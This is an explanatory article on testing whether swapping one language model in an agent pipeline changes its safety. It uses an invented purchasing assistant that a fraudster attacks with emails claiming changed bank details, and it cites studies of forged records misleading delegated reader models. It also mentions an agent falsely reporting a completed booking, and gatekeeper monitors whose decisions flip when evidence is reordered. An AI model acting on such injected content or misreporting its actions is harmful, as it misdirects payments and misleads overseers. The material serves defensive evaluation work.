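# Testing the safety of AI agent systems by replacing one model at a time

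## What a model replacement test is

A model replacement test measures whether an AI agent system becomes more or less dangerous when its operator replaces one of its language models and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Operators replace models because a provider retires one, a newer one scores better, or a cheaper one seems good enough for routine work. Sometimes a provider updates a model without telling the operator. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which such an update reduces the share of tickets a customer-support agent routes correctly from 93% on Monday to 71% on Wednesday. That example concerns quality, but safety can shift in the same way, and the shift is harder to detect because unsafe outcomes are usually rarer than wrong answers.

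### The parts of an agent system

An *agent pipeline* is a system in which one or more language models, connected by ordinary software, use tools to carry out a task. The *scaffold* is everything around the models: the prompts, the control flow that determines which model runs next, the tool interfaces, the memory and the message formats. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "harness" and explains that evaluating an agent always means evaluating the harness and model together. A *role* is a place in the pipeline that a model fills. One model can behave quite differently in two roles because each role has its own prompt and tools.

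The running example is an invented company that uses a purchasing assistant with three roles. The *reader* summarises the invoices in suppliers' emails. The *planner* compares those summaries with the company's open orders and works out whom the company owes and how much. The *executor* has access to the bank and sends the payments. Anybody can write to the company's inbox, so the emails are untrusted. The unsafe outcome is a payment to an account that appears in an untrusted email but not in the company's own records. A fraudster tries to cause this by writing that a supplier's bank details have changed.

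The reader has no access to the bank, but it can still cause the harm. If its summary gives the new account number and leaves out that the number came from an unconfirmed email, the planner receives the claim as if it were a fact. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) reports a similar failure in Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. Wang and Mannby planted forged records in a store of files and had the agent answer questions from it. When the strong main model opened the forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs. When a weaker model read the files and reported back, its report included that warning in only 96 of 180 runs.

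A *configuration* is one complete assignment of models to roles, together with the scaffold and the tools. Bhardwaj writes a single agent as a tuple of prompt, tools, model and orchestration logic; for the purchasing assistant the equivalent is

c = (reader model, planner model, executor model; scaffold, tools).

A *swap* replaces the model in one role and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, changing (A, A, A; S, T) to (B, A, A; S, T) swaps the reader. Bhardwaj's definition of the model includes its version and its sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A tester who changes the weights and the temperature together therefore cannot attribute the result to the weights alone.

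A *run* is one execution of one configuration on one task, for instance one batch of emails with the order book in a known state. An *identical rerun* repeats the same configuration on the same task, to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. The *harm rate* is the share of runs that end in the unsafe outcome:

h(c) = (runs of c that end in an unsafe payment) / (all runs of c).

Where the tasks contain attacks, such as the fraudster's email, the harm rate is called the *attack success rate*. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents in simulated workspaces, reports an "unsafe action rate" separately from the task success rate. A company that chose its new reader by task success alone would learn little about harm. With the full scaffold, the model that completed the most tasks (63%) also tied for the highest unsafe action rate (23%), while GPT-5.4 completed 53% of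 tasks and had an unsafe action rate of 7%.

### Deciding whether a run went wrong

Every test needs an *oracle*, which decides whether a run's outcome was acceptable. It can be a rule, a check of the final state or a judging model. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term *oracle problem* for the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. The problem is old. People write some programs to find answers they don't know, so they have no known answer to check the output against.

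For the purchasing assistant, a simple script can do part of the checking by listing the payments that left the bank during a run, looking up each account in the supplier records, and flagging any account that is missing. The script should read the bank's ledger and ignore the executor's own report, because an agent's report can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may announce a booking when the database contains no reservation. The rule concerns where the account number came from, so a run still counts as unsafe if the company paid a new account because of an email, even if the supplier really did change banks.

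The script covers only the outcome that the tester thought of in advance, so a pipeline that never pays anybody has a harm rate of zero. There may be several acceptable answers to whether the planner should have held an invoice back or asked a person about it. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call correctness in agents distributional, because the same request can produce different responses that are all fine. Testers often use another language model to make such judgements, but its verdicts also vary from run to run and need checking against human ones.

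Software engineers found two ways around the oracle problem in the 1990s, and swap tests borrow from both.

*Differential testing* runs comparable implementations on the same input and examines where their results disagree. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL fed randomly generated C programs to several compilers. One example from the results is `if (1.1)`. C counts any non-zero number as true, so a compiler that treats this condition as false has a bug, which shows up as a difference between its output and the other compilers' output. Nobody had to work out the right answer beforehand, which matters when a machine generates millions of tests. The method also works on two versions of one program, and *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes its use in that form at Google.

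*Metamorphic testing* checks whether a required relation between results holds after a known change. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) derives new tests from those a program has apparently passed. In its shortest-path example, the shortest distance from x to y in an undirected graph must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A program that returns two different numbers is wrong, even though nobody knows the true distance. This kind of required relation is called a *metamorphic relation*. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a necessary condition, so a violation indicates a fault, but a pass does not prove that the program is correct. For the purchasing assistant, one relation would be that adding a single email with new bank details to the inbox must not change which accounts receive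 money.

Relations are easy to reuse. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) recommends rerunning a set of them whenever the model or the prompt changes and checking whether the failure rate drifts. Relations also raise false alarms. When his group applied 36 relations to three language models and checked 937 violations by hand, about 62% were real faults.

A swap test fits either description, depending on whether the model counts as part of the program. If it does, pipelines with reader A and reader B are two implementations, and comparing them is differential testing. If the model is a setting of the pipeline, the swap is the known change, and the tester must carefully specify a relation that should still hold afterward, for instance that the harm rate must not rise by more than a stated amount.

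### A swap test, step by step

Suppose the company wants to replace its reader, model A, with the cheaper model B. It has prepared 200 tasks, each an inbox with one fraudulent request. The figures in this example are invented.

1. **Freeze everything except the model under test.** The tester fixes the scaffold, the tools, the tasks and the oracle, and resets the order book and the bank sandbox before each run. If the oracle includes a judging model, the tester fixes its version too.
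2. **Rerun the old configuration.** Last month's results will not do, since the provider may have altered model A since then. Running it twice on all 200 tasks also gives the first measure of ordinary variation. The first pass ends in 6 unsafe payments (3%), the identical rerun in 8 (4%).
3. **Replace one model.** Model B takes over the reader's role, with the same prompt and the same tools. The planner and executor stay on model A.
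4. **Compare the harm rates.** The new configuration makes 22 unsafe payments (11%). Before the test, the company had set a *margin*, the largest worsening in harm rate that it would tolerate, of two percentage points. The observed rise over the first pass is eight.
5. **Inspect the runs that differ.** The tester lines up the two configurations task by task, a *paired comparison*, and reads the records of the tasks on which they part ways.

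| Comparison over the same 200 tasks | Unsafe in both | Unsafe only in the first | Unsafe only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, then reader A again | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Reader A, then reader B | 4 | 2 | 18 |

The bottom row shows the result of the swap, but it would be hard to interpret without the row above it. Six tasks changed outcome even though the system stayed the same. After the swap, 20 tasks changed outcome, 18 of them in the harmful direction. That looks like more than noise, though how many runs it would take to be sure is a separate statistical question.

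Reading the records then shows what happened inside those 18 tasks. B's summaries might present the fraudster's account number as the supplier's without mentioning the email, or they might report the request accurately in an unfamiliar layout that the planner misreads. Both failures lead to the same unsafe payment and the same harm rate, but they need different fixes. Huo and colleagues argue that many agent failures are visible only in this recorded sequence of steps, and that an early mistake can stay hidden until much later in the run.

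### Why agents differ from compilers

When two compilers gave different results for a program, McKeeman's engineers could rely on the difference because running the program again gave the same two results. An agent pipeline can behave differently from one run to the next, even when nothing has been changed. Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably prevent this, since Zheng and colleagues note that hardware and implementation details can still vary the output. So if B pays the fraudster and A does not in a single run, the difference may be due to chance. Huo and colleagues add the environment as another possible cause, alone or combined with the others.

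A test can also miss harm by chance, since a pipeline with a true harm rate of 2% will complete ten independent runs without an unsafe payment about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). Bhardwaj therefore defines a regression as a fall in the pass rate of more than a set tolerance, instead of using the usual definition, which is any difference between the old and new versions' outputs. The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. In a swap test for safety, the equivalent of a regression is a rise in the harm rate of more than the margin.

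The other difference is that neither model is a reference standard. Compiler engineers could settle most disputes by consulting the C Standard, though it left some choices open, and on those two compilers could differ and both be right. They still could not assume that the comparison compilers were correct, and McKeeman reports that most of the bugs his method exposed were in those compilers. Barr and colleagues point out that testing a new version against an old one usually relies on an unstated assumption that the old version was correct.

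That assumption is false for agents. Reader A was already letting through 3% of the frauds. On two tasks, only the pipeline with A paid the fraudster, and a tester who counted every departure from A's behaviour as a fault would have marked B down for getting those right. On four tasks, both pipelines paid him, and a test that looked only for disagreement would have missed all four. The tester therefore also needs to apply the ledger check to each run separately. An unchanged harm rate is little reassurance if the old rate was high.

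### Three questions that one comparison can blur

The company's most immediate question is whether the new configuration is less safe than the old one. To answer it, the company can compare their harm rates on a set of tasks, and this comparison may be all it needs to decide whether to switch. The choice of tasks limits what the company can learn. If the 200 inboxes contain only crude frauds, the comparison provides little evidence about skilled ones.

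It is harder to show that the model is the cause. The identical rerun helps rule out chance, and freezing the scaffold removes most rival explanations, but the swap can still change the messages that pass through the scaffold. For example, a new planner may send the reader different instructions, which would change the reader's behaviour even though the reader itself is the same.

Wang and Mannby show the comparisons needed to narrow this down. In one of their attacks, a forged note signed by a supposed senior archivist claimed that the true record had been misread. With Claude Opus 5 as the main model and the weaker Haiku 4.5 reading the files, Claude Code adopted the false claim on 20 of 180 facts. With Opus 5 in both roles, the count was 0 of 180, so handing the reading to another model was not enough to produce the error. The count was also 0 of 180 with the weaker reader and no forgery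 in the store, so the weaker reader was not just misreading the records on its own. In their own harness, they could also replace the instructions that the main model improvised for its reader with a fixed prompt.

Even a clean causal result can mislead about where the fault lies. A team writes its prompts and tool formats around the model it has, and a new model may do badly because they do not suit it. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) cites results from AstaBench, a benchmark for scientific agents. GPT-5 did slightly better than the older o3 in a generic tool-using loop, yet three specialised agents performed worse with GPT-5 than with the models they were built around. These results measure ability, and safety may not follow the same pattern. But if reader B is failing because of a summary template written for A, rewriting the template may be better than rejecting B. Two models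 can also be harmless when swapped in separately and harmful when swapped in together. Tests of single swaps cannot detect such an *interaction*, the part of an effect that appears only for a combination of models.

A result from one pipeline may not hold in another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models answering directly and through three scaffolds. Each scaffold has its own internal prompts, so the causal estimate is for the whole scaffold as implemented. Wang and Mannby also found that which attack worked depended on the harness. An attack using several forged sources that repeat one falsehood succeeded in none of 180 runs in which OpenAI's Codex delegated the reading, but in 553 of 900 delegated runs in Wang and Mannby's own harness. Those 900 runs combine several sets, so the harness may not be the only difference.

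Suppose another company's purchasing assistant uses the same three models, but its bank tool refuses any account that is missing from the supplier records. Replacing reader A with reader B there would leave the harm rate at zero, so the test would not show that B is just as easy to fool as in the original system.

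## Relations that should hold when a model is replaced

Ordinary metamorphic testing changes the input and leaves the program alone. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication. For a program f and two inputs,

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If two inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, their outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. In the earlier example of the purchasing assistant, x₁ is an inbox, x₂ is the same inbox plus an email with new bank details, and Rₒ requires both runs to pay the same accounts. Both runs use the same program f.

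Swapping a model leaves the inbox unchanged but changes the function f. If we treat the model as a setting of the pipeline, the pipeline becomes a function F(c, x) of the configuration c and the inbox x, and the swap changes c. The same formula still applies, but its justification is weaker. The shortest distance between two points in an undirected graph must be the same in both directions, but nothing comparable guarantees that two language models from different companies will treat a fraudulent email alike. A relation about a swap is therefore usually a requirement that the company sets or a hypothesis about how the models and the scaffold work together.

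### One input change under two models

The tester can usefully combine the two kinds of change by applying the same input change under both models and comparing how often each model breaks the relation. Suppose the company takes 200 honest inboxes and makes a copy of each with the bank-details email added. Adding the email changes which accounts receive money for 7 inboxes with reader A (3.5%) and 21 with reader B (10.5%).

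Under Bhardwaj's rule, if the old version breaks a relation at a rate of at most ε and the new version breaks it at a rate above ε + δ, the difference is evidence of a regression in the property the relation encodes. With ε at 4% and δ at two percentage points, reader B's rate is above the 6% threshold.

The tester doesn't need to know the correct payments for any inbox or trust reader A, but does need to define "the same result". *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents work under production-like stress, compares end states. It pairs task descriptions that should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, whatever actions and wording come in between. For the purchasing assistant, the end state is the bank's ledger. The relation holds if the payments match, even if reader B writes longer summaries and the planner calls its tools in another order.

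This check misses consistent errors. If reader B misreads a supplier's invoice in the same way with and without the extra email, both runs pay the wrong account and the relation holds. Such misses were common when Cho and colleagues tested language models on tasks with known answers. In about 27% of their tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation broke, so checking the relation caught only about a quarter of the wrong answers. The tester therefore still has to run the ledger check on each inbox.

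### Six relations for a swap

An agent system's behavior varies from run to run, so a relation that should hold when a model is replaced has to be about how often outcomes occur. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, describes the same approach for scientific programs that give different results on each execution, and calls it "statistical metamorphic testing". It also warns that an oracle based on statistics will sometimes give the wrong verdict.

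In the table, h(B, A, A) is the harm rate with B as reader and A as planner and executor. The scaffold and tools are always the same. Subscripts number successive batches of runs, and ≈ means equal apart from chance. V is the verdict of a test (pass, fail or inconclusive), A ≡ B means the two models are functionally equivalent in the role, and m is the margin. g(A) is the harm rate of model A tested alone in the reader's job, measured as the share of fraudulent emails for which its summary presents the fraudster's account as the supplier's.

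| Relation | In words | In symbols | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Replacing a model with itself changes nothing beyond chance | h₂(A, A, A) ≈ h₁(A, A, A) | Derived |
| Substitution | A functionally equivalent model leaves the verdict unchanged | If A ≡ B, then V(B, A, A) = V(A, A, A) | Published |
| Margin | Harm rises by no more than the margin | h(B, A, A) ≤ h(A, A, A) + m | Derived |
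| Monotonicity | A model that is safer on its own does not make the pipeline less safe | If g(B) ≤ g(A), then h(B, A, A) ≤ h(A, A, A) | Derived |
| Restoration | Putting the old model back brings back the old result | h₃(A, A, A) ≈ h₁(A, A, A), with B as reader in batch 2 | Derived |
| Exchange | Exchanging models between symmetric roles changes nothing | h(A, B, A, A) ≈ h(B, A, A, A), where the first two places are identical reader roles | Derived |

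The substitution relation comes from Bhardwaj. The other five follow from the definitions or carry over a published idea from a neighbouring problem.

*Identity* has a precedent among the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues compiled from earlier papers. Under one of them, "no transformation", a fake-news detector should give the same text the same label each time it is submitted. If replacing model A with itself changes the results of a swap test by more than chance, something outside the tester's control has changed. The provider may have updated model A, for example, or a sandbox may not have reset. Identity can also hold only because some providers, as Bhardwaj notes, cache their responses to identical inputs, in which case the second batch would partly repeat the first.

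*Substitution*, in Bhardwaj's wording, concerns two agents that are functionally equivalent on a class of inputs, and whether equivalence means much depends on how strictly one takes it. Suppose it means that A and B, given the same emails, produce every possible summary with the same probability. If the summary is the only thing the reader passes on, the relation then follows from arithmetic:

P(unsafe payment) = Σₛ P(reader writes summary s) × P(unsafe payment, given s).

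Only the first factor depends on the reader, so equal readers give equal harm rates. Two different models are unlikely to meet that standard of equality. Real models can meet a looser standard, such as producing the same share of correct summaries, but their harm rates can then differ. For example, readers A and B might each get 95 of 100 summaries right, with A's mistakes in invoice dates and B's in account numbers.

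The verdict is also a coarse basis for comparison, because two equivalent models could easily receive different verdicts. By the formula in *AgentAssay*, with 200 runs and a required pass rate of 85%, a configuration that passes 180 runs gets a "pass" and one that passes 179 gets an "inconclusive".

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, describe the usual practice as loading the same persona, memory and rules onto the new model and assuming that the agent's behaviour will be equivalent. In 5,760 compliance tests across 12 regulated domains with three open-weight models, some replacements changed behaviour significantly and others did not, even though everything outside the model was identical. So one harmless replacement is little evidence that the next will be harmless.

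*Margin* adapts Bhardwaj's definition of a regression. The reader swap in the running example violates it because the new harm rate, 11%, exceeds the original 3% plus two points. Checking whether the true rates, and not just the observed ones, stay within the margin requires a statistical test designed for that purpose. However many runs the company does, four successive swaps could each add 1.9 points and pass, raising the harm rate from 3% to 10.6%. The company can prevent this by always comparing against the same original harm rate.

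*Monotonicity* is the most tempting of the six relations because, if it held, a company could choose models by their safety scores and skip the pipeline test. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), which concerns choosing a model for each module of a larger system, makes a similar assumption about performance. For the sake of analysis, it treats the whole system's performance as increasing with that of each module. It compares this to computer hardware, where a better processor or better memory often makes the whole machine better.

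The safety version can fail even when neither model behaves worse than before. For example, reader A might be careless and usually leave bank details out of its summaries, while reader B always reports the request and adds that nobody has confirmed it. B is the safer reader, but if the planner picks up every account number it sees and ignores the caveat, the pipeline with B pays the fraudster more often. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) notes that tests of a model can inform the evaluation of an agent but cannot establish how every agent using that model will behave. One experiment that varied the models in two roles found more harm with more capable workers.

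*Restoration* matters to any company that relies on being able to roll back to the old model. If the tester resets everything between batches, testing restoration is the same as testing identity, only later. But if the agent has memory, reader B may have spent a month writing notes about suppliers, and a note containing the fraudster's account will still be there when reader A returns.

*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) measured how inheriting an old model's context affects a new model's performance. On web-shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.1 when it worked alone but 28.7 when it inherited the unedited context of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. That is about two thirds of the way down to the smaller model's own score of 12.9. Summarising the context before the handover raised the score only to 37.0. The loss was much smaller in web search, where the score fell from 15.9 to 13.8. These are task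 scores, and the swaps went in one direction only, so they are indirect evidence about restoring a safe model, but they are still a good reason to test a rollback both with B's memory in place and with a clean memory.

*Exchange* applies only when two roles have the same prompt, tools and position, and the purchasing assistant has no such pair. Suppose the company adds a second reader and its software sends each email to one of the two at random. A pipeline with A as the first reader and B as the second should then be exactly as safe as the reverse. If it isn't, the roles are not symmetric, perhaps because the planner sees the first reader's summaries first and gives them more weight. Terragni suggests a related check, that changing the order in which a system calls its agents should not change the final answer, under well-defined constraints. Exchange mostly tests the scaffold, and it is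 useful mainly before an experiment that treats the two roles as interchangeable.

### Using swaps to grade the tests

*AgentAssay*, a single-author technical report from March 2026, also uses model replacement for a second purpose that is easy to confuse with testing the agent. In *mutation testing*, an engineer deliberately plants small faults in a program and counts how many of them the existing tests notice. Each altered version is a *mutant*, and a test suite "kills" a mutant by detecting the change. Bhardwaj, having defined an agent as prompt, tools, model and orchestration logic, adapts the method with operators that each alter one component. Two of them alter the model:

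- The *model swap* installs a different model from the same capability tier, for example Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o.
- The *version downgrade* installs an older or less capable version, for example GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o.

Ordinary software tests kill a mutant when its output differs from the original's. Agents' outputs differ anyway, so Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if at least one test scenario meets one of three conditions:

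- The verdict changes.
- The pass rates differ by at least a set minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The distribution of outputs, or of features of the recorded run such as which tools the agent used, differs significantly.

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out any mutants that are equivalent to the original.

This score measures the quality of the test suite, not the agent's safety. A kill can mean that the new model is better, because a difference in either direction can meet the conditions. The condition on distributions is especially easy to meet. In Bhardwaj's experiments, Mistral-Large-3 produced an average of 561 tokens (word fragments) per trial and Llama-4-Maverick produced 106. A test suite could detect the switch between them from the length of the answers, and so get the maximum score on model mutants even if it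 contained no fraudulent emails.

The idea is more useful for safety if the company counts only changes in the harm rate and includes a swap that it already knows to be harmful. If the company swaps in a reader that reliably falls for the fraud and the test suite shows no rise in unsafe payments, the suite is too weak to show that any other reader is safe.

### Equivalence also needs a test

Both the substitution relation and the mutation score depend on knowing when two agents are equivalent. Bhardwaj defines an equivalent mutant as one with the same output distribution as the original for every input. Nobody can decide in general whether a mutant meets this definition, so *AgentAssay* presumes equivalence when a fixed number of runs on a fixed number of scenarios shows no statistically significant difference.

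This presumption may inflate the score, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. Suppose the suite kills four of ten model mutants and the other six show no significant difference. Excluding all six gives a score of four out of four. If three of them really did behave differently, the score should have been four out of seven, or 57%. Using fewer runs to look for differences makes the problem worse because it excludes more mutants.

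The presumption is risky for safety testing because harm is rare. If reader A leads to one unsafe payment in 50 runs and reader B to three, the difference is far from statistically significant, yet B may still be three times as dangerous. *AgentAssay* includes sample-size formulas and sequential tests that can reduce this risk, but a company still has to use enough runs to detect the size of harm it cares about.

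The substitution relation can also be circular. If the company concludes that A and B are equivalent because the pipeline gave the same verdict with both, the relation cannot fail, since the same runs supply both the premise and the conclusion. The company needs separate evidence that the two are equivalent. The tester could give both readers the same emails outside the pipeline and compare the parts of their summaries that the planner uses, such as the account number and where it came from. If the pipeline's verdict still changed when one reader replaced the other, it would mean that the comparison missed something, that the pipeline sends the readers inputs that the separate test lacked, or that the verdict changed by chance.

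There is little experimental evidence for this framework as a safety test. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj compared several testing methods, but the pass rate stayed at 100% for every model and scenario, so a pass-or-fail test had no drop in success to detect. A method that compares a profile of each run, including tool use and answer length, did detect shifts in behaviour, with a reported power of 86%, but there was no sign that any of them was harmful. Experiments with deliberately induced regressions were still in preparation, and the paper did not evaluate agents under attack.

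### What a broken relation proves

A violation indicates a fault when the relation is a necessary property of a correct program, but only some of the six relations are. If the margin is violated by more than chance would produce, that is enough reason not to buy reader B for this pipeline, whatever caused the harm. A violation of monotonicity does not show that any component is at fault, but it does show that the company cannot judge the reader in isolation. If identity is violated, the tester should distrust the measurements before drawing any conclusion about B.

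These violations do not identify their cause. Terragni contrasts this with classical software, where a failing test points to code that an engineer can fix. With a language model, the root cause may lie in billions of parameters, while the practical repair might be a better prompt or an output filter. In a pipeline, the cause may also be a mismatch between two models that each work well elsewhere.

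Another relation in *AgentAssay* helps locate the fault. If the first component of a pipeline produces a correct intermediate result, the next component should produce a correct final result with at least a stated probability. The company can apply this to the 18 tasks on which only the pipeline with reader B paid the fraudster. If B's summary correctly flags the account as unconfirmed and the planner pays anyway, the handover or the planner needs attention. If the summary presents the account as genuine, the reader is more likely at fault, though the emails or the reader's prompt could be partly responsible.

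### False alarms in a large study

The test itself can also cause a violation. The largest body of evidence on this is a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues, which found that about 62% of violations were real faults, as noted earlier. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and the open-source model Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming how two people or things are related. On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of tests. The rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation, and from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

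The 62% comes from a hand-checked sample, whose size the researchers give as 937 in one place and 967 in another. They drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so relations that rarely fail count as much as those that often do, and the share of real faults among all the violations could differ. The 62% is also an average. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report in *LLMORPH*, which describes the testing tool, that false-alarm rates range from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

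The most common cause of false alarms was a badly altered input. One alteration meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which changed the question too much for the answer to stay the same. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The similarity score used to match answers sometimes failed to recognise "unknown" and a rewording of it as the same answer. The tool could also report a fault when the answer switched between calling Charles II the son and the successor of Charles I, although both are correct. The comparison step caused no false alarms in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which allows only three possible answers.

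The ledger check in the purchasing assistant is also exact, since an account number either matches or doesn't. The remaining weak point is the altered inbox, because if the added email also contains a genuine new invoice, the assistant may be right to pay someone else.

For a swap test, it matters whether the false alarms fall equally on both models. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times. About 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. They did not rerun the tests that had passed, so the figures leave out faults that by chance did not show up the first time. Among the hand-checked false alarms, 46% of those due to a badly altered input failed all ten times, compared with at most 11% of those due to the comparison of outputs. The researchers' explanation is that a bad alteration doesn't depend on the model under test, while the comparison depends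 on how the model happens to word its answer.

If that is right, false alarms from bad alterations will tend to affect readers A and B alike when both process the same altered emails, so they will mostly cancel when the tester subtracts one violation rate from the other. False alarms from comparing text will cancel less completely, because a new model that varies its wording more would break more relations without making more mistakes. The tester should therefore check a sample of violations from both models by hand before concluding that the new one makes more mistakes.

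## How much results vary when nothing is changed

When the purchasing company ran reader A twice on the same 200 inboxes, six tasks had a different outcome the second time, although nobody had changed the system. To tell such differences from the effect of a new model, the tester needs to know what causes them and how large they usually are.

### Where the variation comes from

The first source is the way a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, and for each position it computes a score for every possible next token. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. With scores y and temperature T, the probability of token i is

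P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T).

If only two tokens are possible, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software takes the token with the highest score, so the choice involves no chance.

Outputs still vary at temperature 0 because the scores the model gives to possible next tokens vary slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the example that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1. A model server groups requests from many users into batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. The same prompt therefore gets slightly different scores depending on how busy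 the server is, which can change the output when two tokens nearly tie.

An AI developer asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the developer's engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were identical.

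These differences affect the answers as well as the wording. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. Accuracy on some tasks differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst run. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it never produced identical text in all ten. Longer outputs were less stable, which is a problem for agents. Newer models still vary. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), repeated answers at temperature 0 matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

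Results can also vary when the agent calls tools, because a website may have changed since yesterday or a database may hold one more row. Chawla and Koul (2026) add in *Chronicle* that retries and routing change how many times a step runs. Even a packaged benchmark can drift as the outside software it depends on changes after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re count this drift among the defects that benchmarks accumulate. They found defects of some kind in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work.

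A run may also hit a limit before it finishes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of computing resources. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the success rate rose by six percentage points. Some of that rise came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory, so the limits had changed what the test measured. Provider outages can also cut runs short. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of automated hacking, overload errors during a seven-hour window ended 39 of 100 identical runs with Claude early.

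An interrupted run can look safe in a safety test, because a purchasing assistant that crashes before reaching the bank makes no unsafe payment. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that one benchmark's scorer reported a 0% attack success rate for runs in which the server had rejected every request. They recommend a third verdict, inconclusive, for runs that measured nothing.

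A model that judges the finished run may add noise of its own, since it is subject to the same variation from sampling and serving as any other language model. Its verdict can also depend on irrelevant details. Bounite and Iklassov tested seven models as gatekeepers that approve or block an agent's proposed action. When they showed a gatekeeper the same evidence in a different order, six of the seven changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of 98 proposed actions. In some tests, the choice of judge matters even more than the judge's randomness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 unchanged requests 100 times each, and three automatic evaluators put the attack success rate at 50%, 80% and 100%. A tester who changes the judge between the old and the new model could therefore measure a large difference even if the two models behave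 the same.

Finally, the model behind a name can change between runs, because the provider chooses which build to serve even when the operator pins the name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that the speed, availability, context capacity and protocol behaviour of one hosted open-weight model vary with the provider and the time of measurement.

### How one token changes a whole run

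Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for every later token. In an agent, these tokens include its tool calls, and the tools' replies are added to the input too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one case from beginning to end, in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django.

1. Two runs produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens.
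2. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code.
3. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. The second searched the whole directory.
4. The two searches returned different text, so the models were now reading different inputs.
5. The first run put the new method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second looked at more of the code, found the right place and succeeded.

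A tester who read only as far as step 2 would see two reasonable plans. Such splits come early. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 delayed the split but did not prevent it. The median point at which two runs split was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0.

In a pipeline, a difference between runs in one model's output also changes the next model's input. If the summary of a fraudster's email includes "according to the sender" in one run but not in the other, the planner gets a different prompt in each run, even though the reader, the planner and the email are the same.

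### Two studies of repeated runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which unit tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds, at each model's recommended temperature and at 0, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 recorded runs.

The standard deviation of the success rate, roughly the typical distance of one full pass from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature 0, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and none was smaller than for the same model and scaffold at the recommended temperature. A single pass of 500 tasks could therefore easily show a two-point gain for a model that is no better.

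Results on individual tasks vary much more than these totals do. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. For a purchasing assistant, the at-least-once figure may matter most, because a fraudster can send the same email every week.

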